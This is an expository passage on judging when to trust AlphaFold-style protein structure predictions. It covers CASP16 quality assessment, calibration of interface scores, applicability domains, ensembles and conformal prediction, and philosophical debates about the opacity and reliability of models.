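CASP has tested accuracy estimates for many years, and its organisers describe the estimates that come with protein predictions as "consistently reliable". In 2026 they stopped testing separate programs that estimate the accuracy of other groups' single-protein predictions.

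CASP16 added a test of how well accuracy estimates identify the best prediction. *Highlights of Model Quality Assessment in CASP16* (Fadini, 2025) describes it as one of three tasks; the other two were estimating the overall and local accuracy of complexes. A team called MassiveFold ran AlphaFold with many different settings to produce about 8,040 structures for each target, and participating groups had to find the five most accurate.

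Kryshtafovych and colleagues report results for 24 single proteins whose candidate structures differed substantially in accuracy. They measured accuracy with LDDT, the 0-to-1 score that pLDDT predicts, and calculated how much of it a biologist would lose by taking the top-ranked candidate instead of the best one. The median loss was about 0.02 when candidates were ranked by AlphaFold 2's own estimates and about 0.05 when they were ranked by the best independent methods. This is strong evidence that pLDDT is useful for choosing among predictions of the same protein.

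A model's stated confidence is weaker evidence of whether to trust the chosen prediction than of which candidate is best. If every candidate for a novel protein has an LDDT between 0.30 and 0.32, choosing the wrong one loses at most 0.02, but all of them are poor. CASP16 also had very few proteins with thin alignments. Even ranking can fail when a protein has two real folds. In tests by Chakravarty and colleagues, AlphaFold 2's confidence favoured the lower-energy fold no more often than chance.

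The groups were less successful at choosing among structures of complexes. For most targets, at least one group picked a nearly optimal structure, but no group did so consistently. The best group's program, ModFOLDdock2, did slightly worse than a simple consensus method, which picks the structure most similar to the others. The consensus method had a median loss of about 0.1 on QS-score, which measures from 0 to 1 how many contacts between chains two structures share. Kryshtafovych and colleagues consider this method impractical because it needs hundreds of structures.

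In CASP17, groups also had to estimate the accuracy of their own predictions for nucleic acids and for proteins with bound ligands. This is a harder test because models are less accurate on both. Mao and Yang report that the team from Nankai University and Tianjin came first in estimating accuracy for protein complexes and single nucleic acid molecules, on all three sets of structures in the test. They give no figures for how accurate the estimates were and do not mention estimates for ligands.

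### Turning interface scores into probabilities

Biologists often keep only the predicted complexes whose ipTM is above some cutoff, such as 0.8. AlphaFold's developers did not design ipTM as a probability, so this cutoff does not imply that about 80 percent or more of the kept predictions are right. No single score could be that probability for every purpose, because the chance that a prediction is right depends on how accurate it has to be.

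Sagadinov and colleagues converted ipTM into separate probabilities that a prediction would reach a DockQ of at least 0.23 (acceptable), 0.49 (medium) and 0.80 (high). They used isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never falls as the score rises. For example, if predictions with scores of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 turn out wrong, right, wrong and right, the fitted probabilities are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The method can create ties but otherwise keeps the predictions in the same order, and it requires no change to AlphaFold.

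They tested the method on 62,681 AlphaFold 3 predictions for 1,257 antibody complexes, after fitting it to earlier ones. A second dataset had 5,496 AlphaFold-Multimer predictions for 1,922 complexes of various kinds, which the researchers divided so that no complex was used for both fitting and testing. To measure calibration, they sorted the predictions into ten groups by stated probability and calculated the expected calibration error,

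$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{10}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|,$$

where group $b$ has $n_b$ of the $N$ predictions, a share $\mathrm{acc}_b$ of them are right, and their average stated probability is $\mathrm{conf}_b$. The table gives this error in percentage points.

| Complexes | Source of the probability | Acceptable | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibodies | ipTM read as a probability | 14.6 | 19.1 | 33.4 |
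| Antibodies | Fitted to earlier antibodies | 2.8 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Various | ipTM read as a probability | 7.7 | 19.6 | 44.3 |
| Various | Fitted to other complexes in the dataset | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| AlphaFold Database | ipTM read as a probability | 10.2 | 9.2 | 30.9 |
| AlphaFold Database | Fitted to the "various" dataset | 11.6 | 16.3 | 8.1 |

The last two rows show the results of applying the curves from the second dataset to 304 complexes from the AlphaFold Database, a public collection of predicted structures. The fitted probabilities were worse than plain ipTM for two of the three standards. But ipTM still ranked the complexes well. When one complex met the standard and another did not, the first had the higher ipTM about 87 to 89 percent of the time. The shift therefore changed how likely a complex with a given score was to meet a standard much more than it damaged the ranking.

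The study does not test how calibration changes as complexes become less similar to the training data. The good result on the second dataset is encouraging because its complexes were published after AlphaFold's training cut-off, and the dataset's builders had removed those too similar to the training data. But the researchers did not group the results by similarity, so good average calibration could still hide underconfidence on familiar complexes and overconfidence on novel ones. The results for the 304 complexes show that a curve can fail on a different collection, but they do not show whether novelty caused the failure.

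New curves fitted to some of the 304 complexes worked better. For the high standard, as few as five labelled complexes gave a clear improvement. For the other two standards, about 30 were enough to reduce the calibration error below that of plain ipTM. Thirty is a small number if the structures already exist, but for a new class of complexes a laboratory would have to measure them. Thirty complexes would also not give very precise probabilities. If 15 of 30 predictions with similar scores are right, the 95 percent range for the true rate is roughly 32 to 68 percent.

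In *A simple probabilistic AlphaFold interaction score*, Badonyi and Toth-Petroczy convert predicted aligned error (PAE) into the probability that two amino acids touch. They report good calibration across measured structures, which is useful for typical complexes but leaves open whether the calibration holds for unfamiliar ones.

### Distance from the training data

Chemists had a similar problem long before deep learning, when they used simple statistical models to predict the properties of molecules. Their usual safeguard is an applicability domain, the range of molecules for which they consider a model reliable. A common way to define it for a linear model uses the leverage of a new molecule,

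$$h(x)=x^{\mathsf T}(X^{\mathsf T}X)^{-1}x,$$

where $x$ lists the new molecule's features and $X$ has a row of features for each training molecule. One rule puts a molecule outside the domain if its leverage is more than three times the training average.

Suppose the only feature is molecular weight, and 100 training molecules have a mean weight of 300 and a standard deviation of 50. With a constant term in the model, the leverage is $0.01+(x-300)^2/250{,}000$, and the limit is 0.06. A molecule with a weight of 400 has a leverage of 0.05 and is inside the domain, while one with a weight of 450 has a leverage of 0.10 and is outside.

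If the true relation is linear, the variance in a prediction due to limited data is proportional to its leverage, $h(x)$. Deep networks have no such simple formula, so researchers instead measure the distance to the nearest training cases, and the result depends on the features they choose. In drug binding, similarity to the training data predicted average accuracy across the complexes in Runs N' Poses but was a poor guide to single predictions. A distance measure can still flag errors that the model's own confidence misses, because it does not depend on the model's estimate of its error.

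### Disagreement among models

Another warning comes from training several models, called an ensemble, from different random starting points and comparing their predictions. The training data constrain the models to agree on familiar cases, so disagreement may indicate that a case lies beyond what the data determine. For $M$ models with predictions $f_m$ and average prediction $\bar f$,

$$\frac1M\sum_m(f_m-y)^2=(\bar f-y)^2+\frac1M\sum_m(f_m-\bar f)^2.$$

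The last term is the spread of the predictions, which anyone can calculate without knowing the answer $y$. The models' average squared error is never smaller than this spread. If three models predict 4, 6 and 8, their average squared error is at least 2.67, whatever $y$ is. If they predict 5.9, 6.0 and 6.1, the spread is only about 0.007, but $y$ could still be 10. Disagreement therefore proves that some of the models are wrong. Agreement doesn't show that they are right, because models trained on the same data may have learned the same shortcut.

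ODP-Bench compared methods for predicting accuracy without labels, including one based on agreement between models. For each dataset, Yu and colleagues used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, to compare each method's predicted ranking of the models with their true ranking by accuracy. They counted a method as effective if the correlation was above 0.7. The agreement method met this threshold on 20 of the 29 datasets, more than most of the other methods. Its correlation was 0.98 on microscope images of cells from new experimental batches. On Camelyon17, the tissue images from a new hospital, it was −0.64, so the models the method ranked higher tended to be less accurate.

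Average thresholded confidence (ATC) uses a model's own confidence to predict its accuracy on new data. It learns a confidence threshold on labelled data from the training distribution, then takes the share of new cases above that threshold as the predicted accuracy. The method was effective on 19 datasets, with a correlation of 0.98 on the cell images but only 0.30 on Camelyon17.

The results were worst on three datasets in which the test cases came from a group that contradicts a shortcut. In one, a set of celebrity photographs, most of the blond people in the training data were women. The models tended to classify blond men as not blond with high confidence, and none of the ten methods was effective on this dataset. Yu and colleagues suspect that such overconfidence explains the failures. In support of this, five of the methods did much better on separate categories of objects without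 a strong shortcut.

ODP-Bench covers images and text but not protein models. It also tests whether a method can rank models by their performance on a whole dataset, which is easier than finding one model's wrong predictions. Even if the correlation were 1, a biologist could not use the method to decide which of two predicted structures to believe.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a range for each prediction, with a mathematical guarantee of how often the range contains the true answer. Suppose a chemist has a model $f$ that predicts how strongly molecules bind, and 99 molecules with known binding strengths that were not used in training. The chemist calculates the error $s_i=|y_i-f(x_i)|$ for each, finds the 90th smallest, $\hat q$, and gives the prediction for a new molecule as the range $f(x)\pm\hat q$. The range will contain the true answer at least 90 percent of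 the time, however bad the model is, though a bad model will produce a wide range.

The guarantee requires the 99 molecules and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 cases is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90 percent chance of being among the 90 smallest. If the new molecule comes from a different distribution, its error may be more likely to be among the largest, and the guarantee no longer holds.

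Even when cases are exchangeable, the guarantee holds only on average. If 90 percent of molecules are familiar, the ranges could contain the answer for 95 percent of the familiar molecules but only 45 percent of the novel ones, and still contain it for 90 percent overall, because $0.9\times0.95+0.1\times0.45=0.9$.

In 2019, Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues published a weighted version for covariate shift. It uses the same density ratio as the reweighting of training cases, $w(x)=q(x)/p(x)$. Each known molecule gets the share

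$$\frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{99}w(x_j)+w(x)}.$$

The chemist adds up the shares from the smallest error upwards and uses the error at which the sum reaches 90 percent. The new molecule also has a share, $w(x)$ divided by the same total weight. Its true error is unknown, so the chemist treats it as infinite. If all the known molecules have a weight of 1 and the new one has a weight above 11, its share exceeds 10 percent. The known molecules' shares then add up to less than 90 percent, so the range is infinite.

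An infinite range is correct, since the known molecules contain too little information about such a case. But the chemist gets it only by knowing the density ratio. For novel molecules, $p(x)$ is close to zero, and there are few or no examples to estimate it from. If the estimated ratio is too small, the range will be finite and too narrow, with no sign that anything is wrong.

### When to trust a low score or a high one

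Suppose a confidence score is high for 80 percent of a model's correct predictions and 40 percent of its wrong ones, on both familiar and novel proteins. The score then separates right from wrong equally well in both groups, but the chance that a high-scoring prediction is correct still depends on how often the model is right in that group.

| Proteins | Predictions that are right | Right, if the score is high | Wrong, if the score is low |
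|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 90% | 95% | 25% |
| Novel | 30% | 46% | 88% |

On novel proteins, a low confidence score is good evidence that the prediction is wrong, but even a prediction with a high score is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. A few labelled cases can correct this kind of failure, as they did for the AlphaFold Database complexes.

A low score can have causes other than a wrong prediction. A low pLDDT often marks a stretch of protein with no fixed shape, and so no single correct structure to predict. A low ipTM may come from a floppy tail far from the contact. A low score is still a good reason to check the prediction before relying on it.

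A high confidence score is least informative when a case is new but its input is almost the same as a familiar one. When Masters and colleagues destroyed the binding site, many of AlphaFold 3's high-confidence predictions still had the ligand in its natural pose. According to Technology Networks' *Blind Spots Revealed in AI Tools for Protein Structure Prediction*, George Makhatadze found in a 2026 study of electrostatic forces in predicted proteins that AlphaFold 2 and RoseTTAFold2 produced implausible structures for altered sequences, and that every tool's confidence scores overstated its accuracy. He recommends checking such predictions with physical simulations, which do not depend on the network's error estimates.

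## What does opacity imply for trusting a prediction?

A biologist who doubts a physical simulation of a protein can examine its equations for the forces between atoms. AlphaFold's predictions depend instead on millions of numbers that the network learned in training, which nobody can yet translate into a rule that a chemist could check. Philosophers disagree about how much this matters if the predictions are usually right.

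### Open code, unknown rules

Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know everything about the process at that time that is relevant to whether to believe its result. The process is essentially opaque if human limits prevent the person from ever knowing all of this.

Opacity in this sense depends on the person examining the system. In an example from *Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018), someone who knows a computer's circuits can justify every step of a program that prints "hello world", but most people cannot. Nobody can do this for a large network, because checking a hundred million multiplications at one per second would take more than three years.

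Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, so this kind of opacity is older than deep learning. Forecasters cannot check every step of a numerical weather model either, but they do know which equations its programmers meant it to solve. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, allows for this difference by distinguishing three kinds of transparency. The table gives an example of what can go wrong without each.

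| Transparency | What the user knows | Example of a hidden problem |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Which algorithm the program follows | Improvised patches in a climate model that alter what it calculates |
| Structural | How the code carries out the algorithm | Coding errors in standard cosmology software, which came to light when scientists compared two packages |
| Run | What happened in one particular run, with its hardware and data | Cosmic rays that corrupt the data of a balloon-borne telescope |

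Anyone with a small network's weights and an input can trace the response of every artificial neuron and predict the output. Creel points out that this would not explain why the network classified an image correctly, or how much each neuron contributed. The programmers know the algorithm used to train the network, but not the one it learned. A network can therefore lack functional transparency even when its code and weights are public.

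A model can also be opaque because its developer restricts access to it. In Rockefeller University's *AI could accelerate drug discovery. But only if we can trust it*, the drug researcher Jiankun Lyu called AlphaFold 3 a black box because at the time scientists could use it only on DeepMind's server, with a daily limit. DeepMind has since released the code, which lets researchers run far more tests, but the release doesn't show what the network has learned.

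Florian Boge's 2022 paper, *Two Dimensions of Opacity and the Deep Learning Predicament*, draws a related distinction between opacity about how a network produces its outputs and opacity about what it has learned from the data. The transformer trained on planetary orbits shows why the second matters, because researchers with full access to such networks still disagreed about whether they had learned anything like Newton's law. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, adds that some writers use "opacity" for a property of the system and others for the situation of the people using it. A method for interpreting networks could change the users' situation without changing the network.

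### Trust based on a good record

Reliabilism is the view that a reliable process can justify a belief even if the believer does not understand the process. People trust their eyesight, for example, without knowing how the eye works. On this view, a researcher can also be justified in trusting an opaque model if it is reliable. In Durán and Formanek's version, computational reliabilism, a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation gives trustworthy results most of the time.

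They borrow an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. If a reliable machine makes a good cup of espresso, the next cup will probably be good too, which can't be inferred from a lucky cup made by an unreliable machine. Durán has since extended the view from simulations to algorithms in general, as an alternative to using transparency to justify an algorithm's results.

Durán and Formanek do not ask users to trust a machine just because it worked yesterday. They list four sources of evidence for reliability:

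- Verification and validation, which check that the code solves the intended mathematics and that the results match measurements.
- Robustness analysis, which checks whether differently built models give the same result.
- The history of successes and failures of the techniques used.
- The judgement of experts, who choose the assumptions and can recognise an implausible result.

Their example of robustness compares two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one representing individual people and the other representing whole populations linked by travel. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the population-based one predicted that a larger share of people would fall ill, by 5 to 10 percent.

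Goldman's reliabilism does not require a believer to know that a process is reliable, but Durán and Formanek ask for reasons to trust the checks themselves, and admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* similarly argues that responsible users cannot simply assume a system's results are correct, because an error could have serious moral and legal consequences.

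The best argument for computational reliabilism is that understanding a model is neither necessary nor sufficient for knowing how accurate it is. Meteorologists know the equations in ECMWF's physical ensemble, but the opaque model GenCast gave better probabilities of record heat in 2022 when both were scored against weather station measurements.

In *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, Zakharova (2024) objects that the usual checks do not work for AlphaFold's new predictions, because there is no general theory of folding to compare them with, nobody has measured most of the structures, and experts cannot judge outputs that go beyond what they know. This objection is partly right but too strong, since CASP tests blind predictions and AlphaFold's record there covers some new proteins, though hardly any with few relatives.

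Robustness is also a weaker check for deep networks than for the epidemic simulations, because networks with similar designs and training data may make the same mistakes. For example, AlphaFold 3, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 all still placed an inhibitor in its original position after Masters and colleagues removed its usual contacts with the protein.

### Which record applies to a new protein?

Suppose a model's predictions are accurate for 90 percent of all tested proteins, 80 percent of viral proteins and 40 percent of proteins with few known relatives. A biologist deciding whether to trust its prediction for a viral protein with few known relatives has to choose between these figures, all of which are correct. This is an instance of what philosophers call the generality problem, which arises because reliability is a property of a type of process and each prediction belongs to many types.

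The success rate for viral proteins with few relatives, the natural class to use, cannot be calculated from the other figures. If these proteins make up at most a fifth of the viral proteins and at most two fifths of the proteins with few relatives, their success rate could be anything from 0 to 100 percent. They could all be among the viral proteins that the model gets wrong, or all among the proteins with few relatives that it gets right.

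Testing the model directly on the narrow class would settle the matter, but there may be hardly any cases. If researchers have tested two such proteins and the model was right both times, the 95 percent Wilson interval for the success rate runs from 34 to 100 percent. The narrowest class contains only the biologist's own protein, so its success rate is either 0 or 100 percent, and the biologist would have to measure the structure to find out which.

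Stefan Buijsman took up this problem for AI systems in 2022. A system can be reliable over a limited range of inputs but unreliable over all possible ones, so he proposed measuring reliability over inputs similar to the one in question. This seems right, but somebody still has to choose the measure of similarity, and proteins with almost identical sequences can have different folds.

Experiments can sometimes show which similarity measure to use. In drug binding, Runs N' Poses gives good reason to sort complexes by pocket and pose similarity instead of by sequence alone. This only helps where someone has already tested enough complexes of each kind.

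Durán and Formanek acknowledge that a method with a good history in one domain can become unreliable in a completely different one. The difficulty is knowing when one has left the old domain, and here a theory has an advantage. The textbook formula for the time a pendulum takes to swing back and forth is $2\pi\sqrt{L/g}$, where $L$ is its length and $g$ the strength of gravity. Its derivation assumes small swings. Without that assumption, the period is approximately

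$$T\approx2\pi\sqrt{\frac{L}{g}}\left(1+\frac{\theta_0^2}{16}\right),$$

where $\theta_0$ is the largest angle of the swing in radians. At 10 degrees the correction is about 0.2 percent. At 90 degrees it is about 15 percent, and the full calculation gives 18. A physicist who has only ever timed small swings can work this out in advance. A network trained on small swings might predict them equally well, but its weights contain no stated assumption that would warn a user about large ones.

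### Three replies

Theories can also fail without warning. After successfully predicting Neptune, Urbain Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet to explain a small irregularity in Mercury's orbit. No such planet existed, and Einstein showed in 1915 that the irregularity arose because Newton's theory is slightly inaccurate close to the Sun. Nothing in Newton's law had indicated that it would be less reliable for Mercury.

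This shows that a theory may rest on assumptions nobody has noticed, so its stated assumptions are an incomplete guide. They are still more than an opaque model provides. Astronomers also had a definite law to compare with Mercury's orbit, so they could detect the discrepancy and measure it.

A second reply is that scientists have often trusted instruments before understanding them. Humphreys calls it a long-standing question whether users need to know how an instrument works to know that it displays something real. Galileo had no adequate theory of his telescope when he reported moons around Jupiter, but he could check it by pointing it at distant buildings and then going to look at them. One of his critics, Martin Horky, accepted that the telescope worked very well on earth but claimed that it showed false images of the heavens.

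Horky was wrong, but it was reasonable to ask whether a telescope that was reliable for viewing buildings would also be reliable for planets. Other observers checked with other telescopes and saw the same moons moving in a regular way. The case therefore gives more support to trusting a poorly understood instrument after independent checks in the new domain than before them.

The third reply is that biologists can check predictions by experiment, but they can't check all of them. The public archive held about 170,000 structures in 2020, and AlphaFold has since predicted more than 200 million. According to Zakharova, most scientists who use these predictions take them at face value, and any later experiments usually test something else, such as whether a drug works. Testing every prediction would also remove the reason for having the model. It is more practical to test a random sample from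 each class of protein that matters, which gives an estimate of the model's accuracy for the class but leaves some doubt about each member.

### Evidence that links a model to its subject

Emily Sullivan argued in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that the main obstacle to learning about the world from a network is not its opacity but what she calls link uncertainty, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. Doctors have independent evidence that a mole's appearance is related to skin cancer, so a network that classifies photographs of moles can add to their understanding even if they cannot follow its calculations. Without such evidence, a network's accuracy may come from an accidental feature of the photographs.

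Sullivan's argument is about understanding, but this kind of evidence can also help users decide when to trust a prediction. Biologists who know why alignments contain information about structure could anticipate AlphaFold's difficulty with antibodies in CASP16 without looking inside the network.

Knowing how inputs relate to answers can therefore partly show where to trust a network's predictions, as assumptions do for a theory. This knowledge is most useful when the problem is missing information. It is less useful against shortcuts, because hospital staff who don't know that their X-ray machine leaves a recognisable pattern have no reason to expect a network to fail elsewhere.

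### Can an opaque prediction be scientific knowledge?

Zakharova presents the case of AlphaFold as a trilemma, three claims that are each plausible but cannot all be true:

1. AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
2. A prediction that nobody has tested is scientific knowledge only if it follows in an appropriate way from theories, laws or mechanisms that are themselves scientific knowledge.
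3. Scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque, meaning that no human knows it or has any way of accessing it.

To support the first claim, she notes that scientists already use AlphaFold's structures the same way they use measured ones. For the second, she compares a lottery with the return of Halley's comet. Astronomers know that the comet will return in 2061 because a known theory implies it, but someone whose lottery ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of winning does not know that it will lose. She argues that a success rate alone, like the lottery odds, does not give knowledge. The third claim is plausible because if a sealed box of information fell from the sky, nobody would call its contents scientific knowledge.

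A philosopher who ties knowledge closely to experiment could reject the first claim. Zakharova rejects the third, arguing that AlphaFold embodies some principle of protein folding and that this principle can be part of scientific knowledge even though no human knows it.

Zakharova's argument relies on the philosopher Alexander Bird, who holds that scientific knowledge belongs to science as a social enterprise. For Bird, something counts as such knowledge only if it can be true or false, science has ways of filtering out errors, and other work can build on it. AlphaFold's structures seem to meet all three conditions, since each is a claim about a protein's shape, researchers publish tests of their accuracy, and drug designers start from them. Zakharova argues that the hidden principle meets them too, because it drives the choice of what to investigate next.

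This solution is appealing because much scientific knowledge is already beyond any one person. A textbook in a library contains knowledge even while nobody is reading it. But a person could read it, and Bird himself describes access as the main way knowledge comes to play its social role. Zakharova replies that access matters only because humans have done most of the work of science so far.

A more serious weakness is that the solution requires AlphaFold to have learned a principle of folding. Zakharova leaves open whether it learned the real principle or a set of shortcuts. The studies of fold-switching proteins suggest that AlphaFold 2 reproduces some of these proteins' second shapes from its training data. If so, those predictions do not follow from any general principle and, by her second claim, would not be knowledge even when they are correct.

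She considers a weaker second claim, under which we could also accept predictions drawn from enough data by methods that filter out errors. She rejects it because it establishes only that AlphaFold is reliable, which was her starting point, and because the predictions would still rest on a principle that is not itself knowledge. But the weaker claim fits the evidence better, because it does not depend on a hidden law that nobody has found.

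In *Examining the Reliability of AI Predictive Knowledge*, Song (2026) argues that a prediction's reliability depends on what scientists do with it. Following Nancy Cartwright and colleagues, Song describes science as a tangle of measurements, models, instruments and methods that support and constrain one another. A result becomes reliable by working together with many other parts of the tangle. AlphaFold is connected to the tangle through its algorithm and through training structures that laboratories measured and checked. Each prediction must then be connected separately, because a reliable model does not guarantee a reliable prediction. Until that happens, Song regards the prediction as something between a discovery and a justified claim.

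This explains why a structure that dozens of laboratories have used successfully deserves more trust than a new one from the same model. Song's further claim that reliability doesn't come from a match between the prediction and the real protein is harder to accept. Much of Song's evidence for AlphaFold is its agreement with measured structures, including in CASP14. Without such agreement, a tangle could grow around a shared mistake, as happened when several research groups published models with leaked test data.

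A biologist can't use either account to decide whether to believe a prediction for one new protein. AlphaFold's database may count as scientific knowledge overall and still contain wrong structures. A protein that nobody has worked on doesn't yet have a tangle of related research to support the prediction, and the model's stated confidence is least reliable on unfamiliar cases.

### Discovery and justification

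Philosophers of science have long distinguished the context of discovery, in which researchers look for promising ideas, from the context of justification, in which they support a claim with evidence. Eamon Duede argued in 2023 that a network's opacity is a problem mainly when scientists treat its output as a finding. If the output only suggests what to investigate, the eventual finding can rest on other evidence.

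One of his examples comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians suspected that certain geometric and algebraic properties of knots were related, but did not know how. They trained a network to predict an algebraic property called the signature from the geometric ones, and it was right about 78 percent of the time. Three of the geometric quantities contributed most to its accuracy. The mathematicians used them to form a conjecture, found exceptions to it, revised it and proved the revised version. The proof does not depend on the network, and it would be just as valid if the idea had come from somewhere else.

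His other example is a network that predicted where earthquake aftershocks would occur. It ranked a place with an aftershock above a place without one 85 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for the existing theory, and its predictions drew attention to measures of stress that geophysicists had neglected. In 2019, Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo matched its accuracy using a simple regression with two parameters. They also found that distance and slip in the main earthquake could replace the stress measures. The network may therefore have been a poor guide to which measures matter, but other researchers could discover this without understanding how it worked.

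Opacity can still harm discovery if a model decides which data scientists never see. Detectors at the Large Hadron Collider record about 600 million particle collisions a second, and the sorting system keeps about 100. According to Creel, physicists have considered using deep networks for this sorting, and some called the change "a nightmare". A network trained on known kinds of collision might discard an unknown kind, and no analysis of the stored data would reveal the loss. Keeping a small random sample of the rejected collisions would help, but the sample could easily miss a very rare kind.

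AlphaFold can be on either side of Duede's distinction, depending on what a laboratory does with its output.

### One structure, two uses

If AlphaFold predicts a pocket where a drug might bind to the viral protein with few relatives, a laboratory studying the protein could use the structure to choose molecules for testing. There is some evidence that this works. Lyu and colleagues found that AlphaFold 2 structures guided the search for binding molecules as well as measured structures did, though Rockefeller University reports that the study covered only two drug targets. Lyu estimates that a predicted structure could significantly speed up about a third of projects.

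Let $p$ be the probability that the predicted pocket is accurate enough to be useful. Suppose that making and testing a set of molecules costs \$50,000, and that the results are worth \$500,000 on average if the pocket is right and nothing if it is wrong. The tests are worth doing if

$$500{,}000\,p>50{,}000,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>0.10.$$

The laboratory could also use the same prediction in place of an experiment. Measuring the structure would cost \$100,000. If the laboratory skips this and goes straight to a \$2 million programme of drug design around the predicted pocket, it will lose the \$2 million if the pocket is wrong. Assuming that a measurement would reveal the error in time, skipping it makes sense only if

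$$2{,}000{,}000\,(1-p)<100{,}000,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>0.95.$$

The possible success rates for this protein were 90, 80 and 40 percent, depending on the class. All three are far above 10 percent, so the laboratory should use the prediction to choose molecules. They are also all below 95 percent, so it should not use the prediction to replace the measurement. It can reach both conclusions without settling which class is right.

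In other cases, the decision depends on which class of proteins the laboratory uses to judge the prediction. If the design programme cost only \$300,000, the threshold for skipping the measurement would fall to about 67 percent. The laboratory would then have reason to skip it based on the record for all proteins or for viral proteins, but not based on the record for proteins with few relatives. A theory with known assumptions might have narrowed the range, but with an opaque model the laboratory has to narrow it by other means or pay for the measurement.

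Accuracy of 80 percent is enough for one use and far too low for the other, so it does not help much here to call a model reliable because it is right most of the time. Testing the molecules is also an incomplete check on the model. The tests will reveal molecules that do not bind, but not good ones that the laboratory passed over because they did not fit a wrongly predicted pocket.

Cheaper experiments can sometimes replace a full measurement. Suppose the laboratory already has a molecule that binds the protein, and changes one amino acid in the predicted pocket to see whether it still binds. Suppose also that the change stops binding 90 percent of the time if the pocket is right and 20 percent of the time if it is wrong. Each time binding stops, the odds that the pocket is right are multiplied by $0.9/0.2=4.5$. Starting from the least favourable record, 40 percent, three independent results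 of this kind raise the probability to about 98 percent, above the stricter threshold.

The calculation depends on the three tests being independent. If the changes stopped the binding by unfolding the whole protein, all three tests would succeed even if the molecule binds somewhere else. The laboratory would need to confirm that the altered proteins still fold and that similar changes outside the pocket don't stop the binding.
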